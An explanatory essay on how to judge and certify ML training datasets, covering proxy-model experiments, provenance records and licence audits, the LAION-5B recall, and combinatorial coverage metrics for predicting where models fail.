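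Small models often fail hard tests completely, so their scores cannot be used to rank the datasets they were trained on. Magnusson and colleagues partly solved this by measuring how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, even when it gave another answer more. This raised decision accuracy on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%, but it did not help with two mathematics tests.

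### When the forecast breaks

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at each model size. Wang and colleagues object that developers tune the settings of a large model to its data, so a comparison under fixed settings can pick the wrong corpus. They compared the DataComp-LM corpus with a version from which they had removed more repetitive text. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, reversed their ranking.

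Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the error on held-out text by about −η*a* + η²*b*/2, where *a* measures how well the step's direction suits the held-out text and *b* measures how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer. If dataset 1 has both the larger *a* and the larger *b*, it reduces the error more than dataset 2 when η is below 2(*a*₁ − *a*₂)/(*b*₁ − *b*₂), and less when η is above it.

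Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a very low learning rate, at which *a* determines the ranking. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each one. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75. At much lower rates, it rose above 0.92. This is good evidence that a badly run proxy experiment can misrank datasets and that lowering the learning rate can correct much of the error, at least up to about 1 billion parameters.

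Small runs can also mislead when good data is scarce. A training run of *T* tokens that takes a share *h* of them from a dataset of *n* tokens goes through that dataset *Th*/*n* times. If *n* is 120 million, *h* is one half and *T* is 4.8 billion, the model goes through the dataset 20 times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long, it goes through it only 1.25 times. Because the trial repeats the data so much less, it makes a large share of scarce data look better than it will be in the full run.

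Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured this effect by mixing a small set of Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the short trial's estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points. When they cut the trial's Wikipedia set to one-sixteenth of its size, so that it repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. The same correction made the estimate worse for their smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. For the largest model, extrapolating from two uncorrected trials of different lengths worked about as well as the correction, but used 19% of the full run's tokens.

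The best mixture can also change with model size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some of these changes are predictable. A mixture calculated from small runs for a model with 700 million parameters beat the mixture that was best at 200 million.

Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered web text was worse than all five filtered versions they tested at low compute, but became the best of the six with larger models and longer training. They estimate that the same would happen for the full 240-trillion-token collection at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. A small-scale result that favours filtering could therefore remain correct for years, but tests on small models alone could not have shown at what scale it would stop being correct.

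Pretraining scores are also an imperfect guide to the model users receive, which has usually been trained further. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models on nine data mixtures and then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. The average correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for those with 1 billion. Correlations were higher for science and common-sense questions, and negative for a few tests at the smaller size. A corpus chosen on pretraining scores may therefore lose its advantage after fine-tuning.

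Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more pessimistic. When models are trained on the same data, those that predict text equally well also have similar abilities, so researchers can compare designs by prediction error alone. This no longer holds when the data changes, and they conclude that small experiments can give only limited guidance on data choices. However, they did not compare corpora, and Magnusson and colleagues got useful rankings by testing small models directly on the tasks. The warning therefore applies mainly to teams that choose data by prediction error alone.

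A proxy experiment cannot establish its own reliability at a larger scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes this point about small models in general and recommends further experiments at larger sizes. DataDecide includes such experiments up to 1 billion parameters, and DataComp-LM up to 6.9 billion. Applying the 80% figure to a model many times larger is an extrapolation.

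### Testing the product instead of its ingredients

A related argument applies to any kind of model. Harm comes from what a product does, so engineers should test the product. In the 231-chip test, they run finished chips in an oven rather than infer their reliability from the purity of the silicon. On this view, a team that wants to know whether a detector misses children should show it images of children, because a count of children in the training set is only indirect evidence.

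Indirect measures can also become goals in themselves. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers on testing neural networks and found that 21 did not use their tests to improve any model. They criticise work that judges new tests only by how much the tests increase coverage, commonly measured as neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a set of test images activates.

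They then checked whether such metrics identify images that a model gets wrong. For each of six image classifiers, they split 1,000 images into 40 random groups and compared each metric's value for a group with the model's accuracy on that group. They repeated this with images altered by common corruptions, such as changes in brightness, and with images altered to fool the model.

They concluded that none of the metrics correlated with accuracy on the corrupted images. On unaltered images the results were mixed. A useful metric should have had a strongly negative correlation, but the correlation for neuron coverage ranged from 0.05 to 0.69. Another metric's correlation varied from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the model. But a third metric, which measures how unusual an image is compared with the training data, had correlations between −0.79 and −0.93 for all six models.

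One metric in the study worked well on familiar images, so the study does not discredit every indirect measure. But that metric worked much less well once conditions changed, which is when a safety engineer would need it most. The evidence also applies to training data only by analogy, because these metrics choose test images for an existing model. It supports requiring anyone who proposes a dataset metric to compare it with the performance of trained models.

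### The engineers' replies

The engineers who want to qualify datasets reply that benchmark averages hide rare, dangerous failures. Suppose 1% of a pedestrian detector's test images show low sun, and a gap in the training data cuts its accuracy on them from 95% to 45%. Overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. In DataDecide, the standard deviation between repeated runs on the same corpus was as high as 2 points, so a half-point difference could easily go undetected.

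This objection to averages is sound, but the team can report results for low-sun images separately if it has thought of low sun and has enough images of it. By the 3/*p* rule, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 images. Small proxy models are also limited as a test, because some behaviours appear only in larger models. The main data-curation experiments also don't test for dangerous failures. Li and colleagues list safety among the subjects that DataComp-LM should cover in future.

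The engineers also point out that a test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same gaps. If both contain only airports with a single runway, as the first version of LARD did, comparing models will not reveal a problem with parallel runways. Reusing test images to make training images can also inflate the score. In one of Ghamizi and colleagues' experiments, a retrained model classified 88.0% of independent test images correctly, but 95.2% when its new training images had been made from the test images.

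I consider this the engineers' best reply.

A team cannot judge a test set by training a model on it, because it uses the test set to judge models. It has to decide which conditions the test set should contain and whether the labels are right, which requires a dataset specification and checks against it. The engineers' method therefore remains necessary for test data, even if proxy experiments replace it for training data. Some members of Delseny's working group proposed a similar division.

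When a team changes only the data between proxy training runs, it can attribute the difference in results to the data. Magnusson and colleagues included versions of one corpus without its computer code or its Reddit posts, and such comparisons show what each ingredient contributes. The remaining objection, that proxy training gives no reason why a model is safe, is therefore only partly right. The comparisons do not explain how the model will behave in untested conditions, and a safety argument needs some basis for that, but a threshold of 10,000 annotated images does not provide one either.

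### A proxy run as an acceptance test

A team can use a proxy run as an acceptance criterion. It trains the same small model on the candidate dataset and on a reference dataset it has already accepted, using several random seeds for each. It rejects the candidate if the models trained on it do worse than those trained on the reference by more than a set margin on any specified condition. The team can record the score and the threshold before it starts the expensive training run.

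The comparison with a reference matters because small models are better at ranking datasets than at predicting a large model's exact score. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. A proxy run can therefore support the claim that a new corpus is no worse than the last one, but not the claim that the final model will make fewer than one error in 10,000.

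The margin has to allow for random variation between training runs. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.6 points. A measured drop of less than about 2.7 points could therefore be due to chance, by a one-sided test at the 95% level. More runs would narrow the margin but take more compute.

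At DataComp-LM's smallest size, three training runs on each of two datasets take 6 × 26 = 156 H100 hours. A metric computed directly from the data, such as the check on sun elevation, can take far less compute. Still, the six runs together use about 4% of the compute for a single run at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much smaller fraction of the compute for training a frontier model.

Newer methods need even less compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) trained proxy models with 4 million to 90 million parameters on DataDecide's 25 corpora. They measured how well each model predicted the successive tokens of expert-written solutions, instead of asking it to solve the problems itself. This ranked the corpora as accurately as ordinary testing of small models, with roughly 10,000 times less compute.

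Finding out whether a proxy test works at all takes even more compute. DataDecide took about 820,000 H100 hours, roughly the same as 220 of DataComp-LM's runs at 6.9 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues released its models so that others would not have to repeat the work. Careful tuning can also take a lot of compute. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings at each model size to get accurate forecasts. That is practical for a model with 4 million parameters, which trains in under an hour on one chip, but at 412 million parameters it would take more than 6,600 H100 hours.

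For a railway-signal reader or a runway detector, a team may not need a proxy, because the final network can be small enough to train many times. The team can then measure the curve *e(n)* directly and set the threshold from it. After that, an inspector can check new datasets by counting, until a change to the network or the training method requires measuring the curve again.

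## The case for certifying where data came from

A certifier can verify where a dataset came from before any model exists, without the curve *e(n)* or proxy runs.

Supporters of this approach also say that grading the content leaves some problems unsolved. A dataset with perfect coverage and flawless labels may still be illegal to use. And if a source turns out to be defective after training, a developer without records can't tell which datasets include it or which models were trained on it.

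### What a datasheet records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows a practice from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset answers questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The dataset's creator has to explain, for example, whether the people in the data consented and how much the crowdworkers earned. The creator also has to give each subgroup's share of the data, and an honest answer would have exposed the shortage of women in the kidney-failure data.

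A datasheet has no acceptance criteria, so it can be complete even if its creator writes that nobody checked whether the sample was representative. In a January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues wrote that they did not intend datasheets to prove what a dataset contains or to track provenance and versions. The final text omits those lines, but it still relies on creators to answer its questions accurately.

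The comparison with electronics is therefore only partial. According to the same draft, the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes standard tests for components, and datasheets complement those standards. Gebru and colleagues provided a datasheet for datasets but no equivalent tests whose results it could report.

### How reliable the records are

Existing licence records are poor, even though checking a licence sounds easier than estimating *e(n)*. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections widely used for fine-tuning. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators searched for the licence that each dataset's creators had given it, then compared the result with the licence shown on three popular websites.

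| Website | No licence shown | Same category as the audit | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The "too permissive" column includes restricted datasets for which the website showed no licence at all. A narrower count isolates the more dangerous mistake. The auditors classed 432 datasets as closed to commercial use, and Hugging Face showed 122 of them as open to it. A company that relied on those labels could have broken the creators' terms without knowing. The auditors suspect that contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data. (Their count treats OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although those terms may not bind people who did not generate the data themselves.)

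The audit also supports the claim that people can check where data came from. By reading papers and project pages, the annotators cut the share of datasets without a known licence from about 70% to 31%. But a licence is a claim by the dataset's creator, who may not own the text in it. The auditors recorded what creators reported and did not assess whether the licences were valid.

The Initiative later looked beyond fine-tuning text. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, by Longpre and colleagues, covers nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. It reports that developers of speech and video models have turned overwhelmingly to web crawls, synthetic data and platforms such as YouTube. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examines how websites' permission signals have changed. Because a site can withdraw permission, a useful record has to include the date the data was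 collected.

Owners also refuse permission in different ways. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a collection of captioned web images, for refusals in places such as image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks. The sets of images found by each method overlapped very little, so a developer who uses only one method will miss most of the refusals the others would find.

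### Standards and public summaries

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers record at least the source, collection method, licence, filtering and deduplication rules, and exact version used in training for each part of a pretraining corpus. They would also log who approved the training run and any exceptions for particular sources. China's standard for generative AI also has rules about sources. NISO (2026), a US standards body for publishing and libraries, is starting work on provenance in AI systems, but expects to run a pilot before making a formal recommendation.

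The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish part of this record, as a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the summary must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must describe their data sources, the types of data, and how they collected and filtered the data. For scraped data, they must name the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies.

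A list of domains helps a publisher find out whether a developer used its site, at least if the site is large. It doesn't identify individual pages, and a small site may have been used even if it isn't listed. An engineer would still need the developer's internal records to trace one defective document.

### Proving which data trained a model

A public summary also depends on the developer's honesty. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model.

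A developer can provide such a proof by training inside secure hardware. In *Laminator* (2024), the hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the dataset and the resulting model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to a fixed dataset and model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data and get answers they can verify.

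Zero-knowledge proofs are usually too slow for large models, so Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, rely on spot checks. Their program makes a record of every training step:

1. It stores a hash of the data used in the step.
2. It stores fingerprints of the model's parameters before and after the step.
3. It links the record to the previous one, so that nobody can change an old record without breaking the chain.
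4. It replays a random 1% of steps to check that the stated data really produces the recorded change.

If replays were the only check, a developer who used undeclared data in *k* steps would escape detection with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for one step and about 5% for 300. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and training the largest took at most 19% longer than usual. The fast version assumes that developers cannot tamper with the recording program, even though it runs on their own machines.

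These methods prove which files a developer used, but not that they were fit to use. A developer could provide a valid proof for a dataset with the wrong licence. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that verifying training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

Cryptography can certify some facts about content too. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a way to prove that a hidden dataset has a required distribution. The check used few computing resources and made no errors, but proving that the model was trained on the same data required secure training, which was too resource-intensive to use widely. In principle, a carmaker could use such a proof to show a regulator that 12.5% of the pedestrians in its dataset are children without handing over the images. The carmaker and the regulator would still have to agree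 on why 12.5% is the right number.

### Approving a corpus source by source

GPT-NL, a Dutch language model funded by the Dutch government, is an example of source approval for pretraining. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part of its training data, which contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of German and Danish. The model also uses about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, but the team will release only descriptions of that data.

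A source has to be useful, carry a licence that allows commercial use, and not contain large amounts of harmful or biased text. The team interprets the licence rule strictly. It accepts public-domain text and text under two Creative Commons licences, CC-0 and CC-BY. It excludes Wikipedia because the site's licence requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms, and a court might decide that a language model is an adaptation of its training data. To replace some of the lost facts, the team generated Dutch sentences from entries in Wikidata, a database with a more permissive licence.

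The rule removed almost all web text. A program searched seven Common Crawl releases for pages with Creative Commons licences and found 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch. Some of the licences did not cover the whole page, for example when a footer stated only that the site's icons were CC-BY. So the team kept only pages with an accepted licence in the header or footer, from domains that someone had checked by hand. This left 37 million words, less than 2% of the Dutch text the program found.

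Each source then goes through the same review:

1. The team collects what it can about the source, for example by talking to the people who made it.
2. It runs a representative sample through the first filters, which score the text on five languages and 11 simple measures, such as repeated lines.
3. Reviewers read examples close to each cutoff and adjust the cutoffs for that source. A language filter might score a dialect as "less Dutch", for example, and remove text that the team wants to keep.
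4. The team filters the whole source and removes personal data, harmful language and duplicates.
5. It carries out a risk analysis.

The risk analysis considers how harmful language, leftover personal information or low quality might damage a model. The team can then reject the source. If it accepts the source, it assigns a risk level, which helps determine how often the text is repeated in training. Van Oort and colleagues say high-risk sources will generally be repeated less, but they don't give multipliers. As a hypothetical example, if two sources each had a billion tokens and the team used the low-risk one four times and the high-risk one once, the low-risk source would supply 80% of their combined training tokens.

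The team sometimes overrides its own criteria. It accepted historical archives that contain a lot of harmful content because they also preserve Dutch history and culture. To check for personal information that the software had missed, reviewers read only 100 documents, and they found none. If the sample was random, the 3/*p* rule gives 95% confidence only that the software missed personal information in fewer than about 3% of documents.

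GPT-NL shows that a team can approve a pretraining corpus by source at a scale of about 520 billion tokens, roughly 0.2% of the 240 trillion tokens in the DataComp-LM collection. It is weaker evidence for certifying origin instead of grading content, because the review does both. Licences determine which sources can enter, but the risk level comes largely from reading the text. Van Oort and colleagues also report no experiment on whether the sources they rated high-risk make a model behave worse.

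### Recalling LAION-5B

Manufacturers use serial numbers to find the products that contain parts from a defective batch. LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.8 billion links to web images with captions, shows how far this kind of tracing works for data. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. Thiel found them mainly by comparing image hashes with lists kept by child-protection organisations. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, someone had already flagged a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, and an engineer on the dataset replied in March 2023.

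LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December 2023. LAION (2023) reported that, according to Hamburg's data protection authority, EU privacy law also required the abusive material to be deleted immediately. But LAION had distributed only links, so anyone who had already downloaded the images had a separate copy. LAION could only urge those users to delete or clean their copies.

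A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed eight months later. LAION (2024) matched the dataset against millions of hashes from child-protection organisations and from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It could do this without opening the images because it had stored a hash of each one in early 2023, originally to stop attackers from swapping the images behind the links. Owners of old copies can compare them with the new version and delete whatever is missing from it. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time.

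This part of the recall worked well, but only for material the organisations already knew about by July 2024, because a hash list cannot identify an image that is not on it. LAION also concluded that its original content filters were not reliable enough on their own, which supports checking data against external records.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time of the re-release, but this did not delete the copies people had already downloaded. That November, a Partnership on AI case study (2024) reported that offenders on the dark web still used models based on version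 1.5 more than any others to generate abusive images.

A smaller case had a similar result. In the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, analysts report finding nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors in NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors. The images were removed from the website that had offered the dataset since 2019, but this did not affect models already trained on it. Of 50 academic projects the analysts reviewed, 29 had used such a model and 13 had used the dataset itself.

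### Does origin predict how a model behaves?

A licence cannot affect training directly, because a model learns the same thing from a given text whether it is licensed or stolen. The text's origin could still predict the model's behaviour indirectly, because court rulings differ from forum posts in ways that affect what a model learns.

The evidence for this is thin. None of the audits above involved training models to test whether better-documented data led to fewer errors. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) warns that comparisons between music models do not isolate the effect of licensing, because the models also differ in their data, size and how they were tested. In its main table, 43 of 105 rows describe the training data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web.

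Text datasets also differ in content depending on their licence. Mahari and colleagues found that datasets closed to commercial use covered an average of 3.4 types of task, compared with 1.7 for those open to it. Models had generated about 46% of the closed datasets and 13% of the open ones. If a model trained on open data did worse, the cause could be the narrower range of tasks rather than the licence. A company that filters by licence also changes what its data covers, and should measure that change.

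The DataComp-LM experiments provide more direct evidence, and they do not support using source names to predict how data will perform. Adding the same well-regarded sources improved one corpus and made another worse. A full record would also name the tool that extracted the text from web pages, but nobody could have known from the record alone that one tool was worse.

In a passage about LAION-5B quoted by 404 Media, the Stanford researchers wrote that the abusive images probably had some influence on the models. They could not say that this influence went far beyond a model's ability to combine sexual content with images of children, which it can learn from legal pictures. A developer could therefore remove every illegal image and still produce a dangerous model, and checking the origin of each image would not reveal the danger because it comes from the combination.

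### Diagnosis and liability

Supporters of provenance can reply that they never claimed it would predict failures. A chip's lot number doesn't predict whether the chip will fail either, but after a failure the manufacturer can use it to find which other chips to examine. Provenance records similarly let a developer find all the data that came from a bad source. They also show who supplied the data, on what terms, and who approved it, which matters when a court has to decide who is responsible.

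Software may make provenance records more useful for tracing a model's errors. *DataDignity*, for example, addresses the task of ranking the documents in a corpus by how well they support a model's answer. An investigator could use such a ranking to find the likely source of a false statement. The ranking would be only a lead, because a document can support an answer without having caused it. To confirm the cause, the developer would have to retrain the model without the document and see whether the error disappears.

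The reply also limits the use of a provenance certificate as an acceptance criterion. A certificate can justify rejecting data that is stolen, untraceable or on a list of known illegal material, because the origin or the match is itself the defect, but it doesn't show that the remaining data is safe to train on.

Diagnosis is also much more useful when the developer can act on it. If the bad source is in a small fine-tuning set, the developer can remove it and repeat fine-tuning from a saved copy of the pretrained model. If it is in the pretraining corpus, the only sure way to remove its influence is to repeat pretraining, and even that does not recall copies of the old model. Mahari and colleagues describe training as "largely irreversible" for this kind of reason. Developers therefore need to check pretraining sources before the run starts, while they can still leave one out.

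## Whether coverage and representativeness predict failures

A dataset with a perfect record of its origin can still lack some of the conditions in which its model will be used. Engineers measure coverage and representativeness to find such gaps before training. Experiments support using these gaps to predict where a model is likely to make errors, at least when engineers count the right conditions. The evidence is mixed on whether scores for coverage and representativeness can predict which of two datasets will produce the better model. Several results count against the strongest claim, that a score above a threshold guarantees good performance.

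### Counting combinations

The main measure of coverage comes from software testing. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites studies in which most software bugs depended on one or two input settings, and progressively fewer depended on three, four or more. A tester can therefore catch most bugs by trying every pair of settings instead of every combination.

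Self-driving car accidents also tend to involve combinations of conditions. In *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A dataset might contain many white trucks and many bright skies but never both in one image.

A *t*-way combination is a set of values for *t* factors, such as "night and rain" for *t* = 2. Let *D*ₜ be the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in dataset *D*, and *U*ₜ the set of all those that could occur. Combinatorial coverage is the share that appears at least once:

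CCₜ(*D*) = |*D*ₜ| / |*U*ₜ|

The bars stand for the number of combinations in a set. Suppose images for a pedestrian detector vary in three ways: day or night, dry or rain, and pedestrian or no pedestrian. Each of the three pairs of factors has four combinations of values, for a total of 12. Every image covers three of them.

| Image | Light | Weather | Pedestrian | Pairs covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
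| 1 | Day | Dry | No | 3 of 12 |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Yes | 6 of 12 |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Yes | 9 of 12 |
| 4 | Night | Rain | No | 12 of 12 |

Four images cover 100% of pairs, but none shows a pedestrian on a rainy night. Counting three-way combinations would reveal this gap, because only four of the eight appear. Four more images would bring three-way coverage to 100% too, but nobody would expect a network to learn to detect pedestrians from eight images.

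Combinatorial coverage suits software tests better than training datasets because it measures only whether a condition appears at least once. Many software faults are deterministic, so one test with the right inputs is enough to find them, but a network usually needs many examples of a condition to learn it.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a related measure for comparing two datasets. If *S* is the training data and *T* is data from the place where the model will work, set-difference coverage is the share of *T*'s combinations that are missing from *S*:

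SDCCₜ(*T* ∖ *S*) = |*T*ₜ ∖ *S*ₜ| / |*T*ₜ|

A high value means a large gap. If the training data contains only the first three images in the table and the model will be used on all four, the value is 3/12, or 25%. Swapping the two datasets gives 0/9, or zero, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one.

### Planes in California

Lanus and colleagues tested the measure on a model that had to tell whether small satellite photos from California showed a plane. *ATTL*, by Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, reports the figures and extends the experiment. The only recorded condition was whether a photo came from the north or the south of the state. The researchers therefore derived 12 factors from the colours, such as average redness and variation in brightness, and divided each into three ranges. Combining each range with "plane" or "no plane" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

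| | Southern photos | Northern photos |
|---|---|---|
| Number of photos | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs covered | 60 of 72 (83%) | 67 of 72 (93%) |
| Pairs missing from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

A model trained on southern photos was 98% accurate on photos from the south but only 92.19% accurate on those from the north. A model trained on northern photos had no such drop when tested on southern ones, so the northern dataset transferred better even though it was smaller. Choosing between the datasets by set-difference coverage would have picked the northern one, while choosing by number of photos would have picked the southern one. But this is a single pair of datasets, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

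Ahamed and colleagues then used the gap to decide what to add to the southern training data. They selected every northern photo containing a combination of three to five values that no southern photo had. For comparison, they added the same number of randomly chosen northern photos. Each figure below is the average accuracy of three models on the remaining northern photos.

| Photos added | Chosen from the gap | Chosen at random |
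|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

Adding 395 photos from the gap worked better than adding 879 chosen at random. But the researchers removed the added photos from each test set, so choosing the hardest photos for training also made the test easier. They acknowledge this problem.

Assuming both models do equally well on photos outside the gap, the easier test would explain the whole difference at 395 photos only if the model retrained on randomly chosen photos got about 47% of the gap photos wrong. At 879 photos, an error rate of about 14% would be enough. The benefit of choosing 395 photos from the gap is therefore probably at least partly real, but the benefit at 879 could come entirely from the easier test.

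### Where the errors fall

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested more directly whether gaps show where a model fails. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether that digit had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and where the image fell on a map that places similar images near each other. To make the map, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and divided the space of compressed images into 25 regions.

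An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of values was missing from the training data.

| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy on covered | Uncovered images | Accuracy on uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 2,126 | 10% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, which is good evidence that gaps in coverage help locate errors. But most errors were on covered images. At 45°, the network got about 4,240 covered images and 1,380 uncovered ones wrong, so an engineer who examined only the uncovered images would have missed three-quarters of the errors.

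The result also depended on the choice of factors. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the position on the map. Loops and ink density hardly change when a digit is rotated, so measuring them did not reveal the problem with rotation. An engineer who already knew that rotation was the danger could have recorded the angle, but it is harder to list the factors that matter before anyone has seen the model fail.

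Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a presentation with the same title, describe an experimental way to find those factors. They systematically left particular conditions out of training data from RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft, and tested whether this affected a detector's precision (the share of its reports that are correct) and recall (the share of aircraft it finds).

Leaving types of landscape, times of day or image resolutions out of the training data had a statistically significant effect on both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the camera's viewing angle affected neither. The tests don't measure how large these effects are. They could still save a team from collecting images at every viewing angle when it needs more hours of the day, but the team would have to train detectors to find this out.

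Cody and colleagues also found a case in which filling gaps did not help. They took the network trained on upright digits and trained it further on digits rotated by 60°, 75° or 90°. Training on only uncovered images brought no improvement, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling from the map regions that contained uncovered images worked better. The uncovered images may have been too unusual for the network to learn much from them about ordinary rotated digits. Images from coverage gaps can therefore be useful for testing a model even when adding them to the training data does not improve it.

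### Six datasets and a problem of group size

If the usefulness of coverage depends on the factors, a program might find better ones. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, tried this with metric learning, which transforms data so that examples of the same class lie closer together and those of different classes lie farther apart. They used six public datasets, ranging from wine to breast cancer, with 178 to 3,810 records each.

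The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each dataset. They separated the test records that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, then calculated the share of the training data's combinations missing from each group. They treated a larger difference between the groups as a sign that coverage could predict errors.

Cody and Freeman compared the original features with the transformed ones in 18 comparisons, using combinations of two, three and four values. Metric learning increased the difference in ten comparisons, did not change it significantly in five and reduced it in three, all in a dataset about rice grains. They conclude that metric learning helps, but that the results depend heavily on the dataset.

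There are two reasons to discount even this result. The study counted only the best of three metric-learning methods in each comparison. It also learned the transformation from all the data, including the test records and their labels, which an engineer forecasting failures would not have.

Unequal group sizes are another problem. A classifier with 90% accuracy gets nine times as many records right as wrong, and the smaller group will usually contain fewer combinations even if the errors are random. This could explain why the difference between the groups grew with accuracy and almost disappeared for a classifier that was right about half the time. Comparing groups of equal size would show how much of the difference remains.

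### Ranking whole datasets

A team choosing between two datasets needs a score that ranks the better one higher, and the handwritten digits show that a coverage score can fail to do this. As the rotation increased from 15° to 90°, the network's accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of the rotated digits' combinations that were missing from the training data rose only slightly and unevenly, from 7% at 15° to 5% at 30°, 10% at 45° and 9% at 90°.

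The reverse measure, the share of the training data's combinations that were missing from the rotated digits, did track accuracy. It rose steadily from 4% to 28%. This is a useful sign that the two sets differ, but it does not identify anything the training data lacks. An acceptance criterion that limited gaps in the training data would have used the measure that did not track accuracy.

Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, one of 9,000 digits rotated by 15° and one of 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. They trained a network on each and tested both networks on digits at 30°, 45° and 60°. The first training set lacked 7.8% of the combinations in the test digits and the second lacked 7.0%. The networks' overall accuracy was about 73% and 85%, respectively. The set with better coverage produced the more accurate network, but the coverage difference of less than one percentage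 point gave little indication of the roughly 12-point gap in accuracy. The second set was also larger and included one of the test angles, so its advantage may not have come from coverage.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, give the clearest account of when coverage should matter. Suppose a collection consists of *r* equally large groups of near-duplicates, and a model needs only one example from each. A team that picks *k* examples without looking at the groups will cover, on average, about

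*r*(1 − (1 − 1/*r*)ᵏ)

of them. With ten groups and ten examples, that is about 6.5. A team that picks each example for what it adds to the others will cover all ten.

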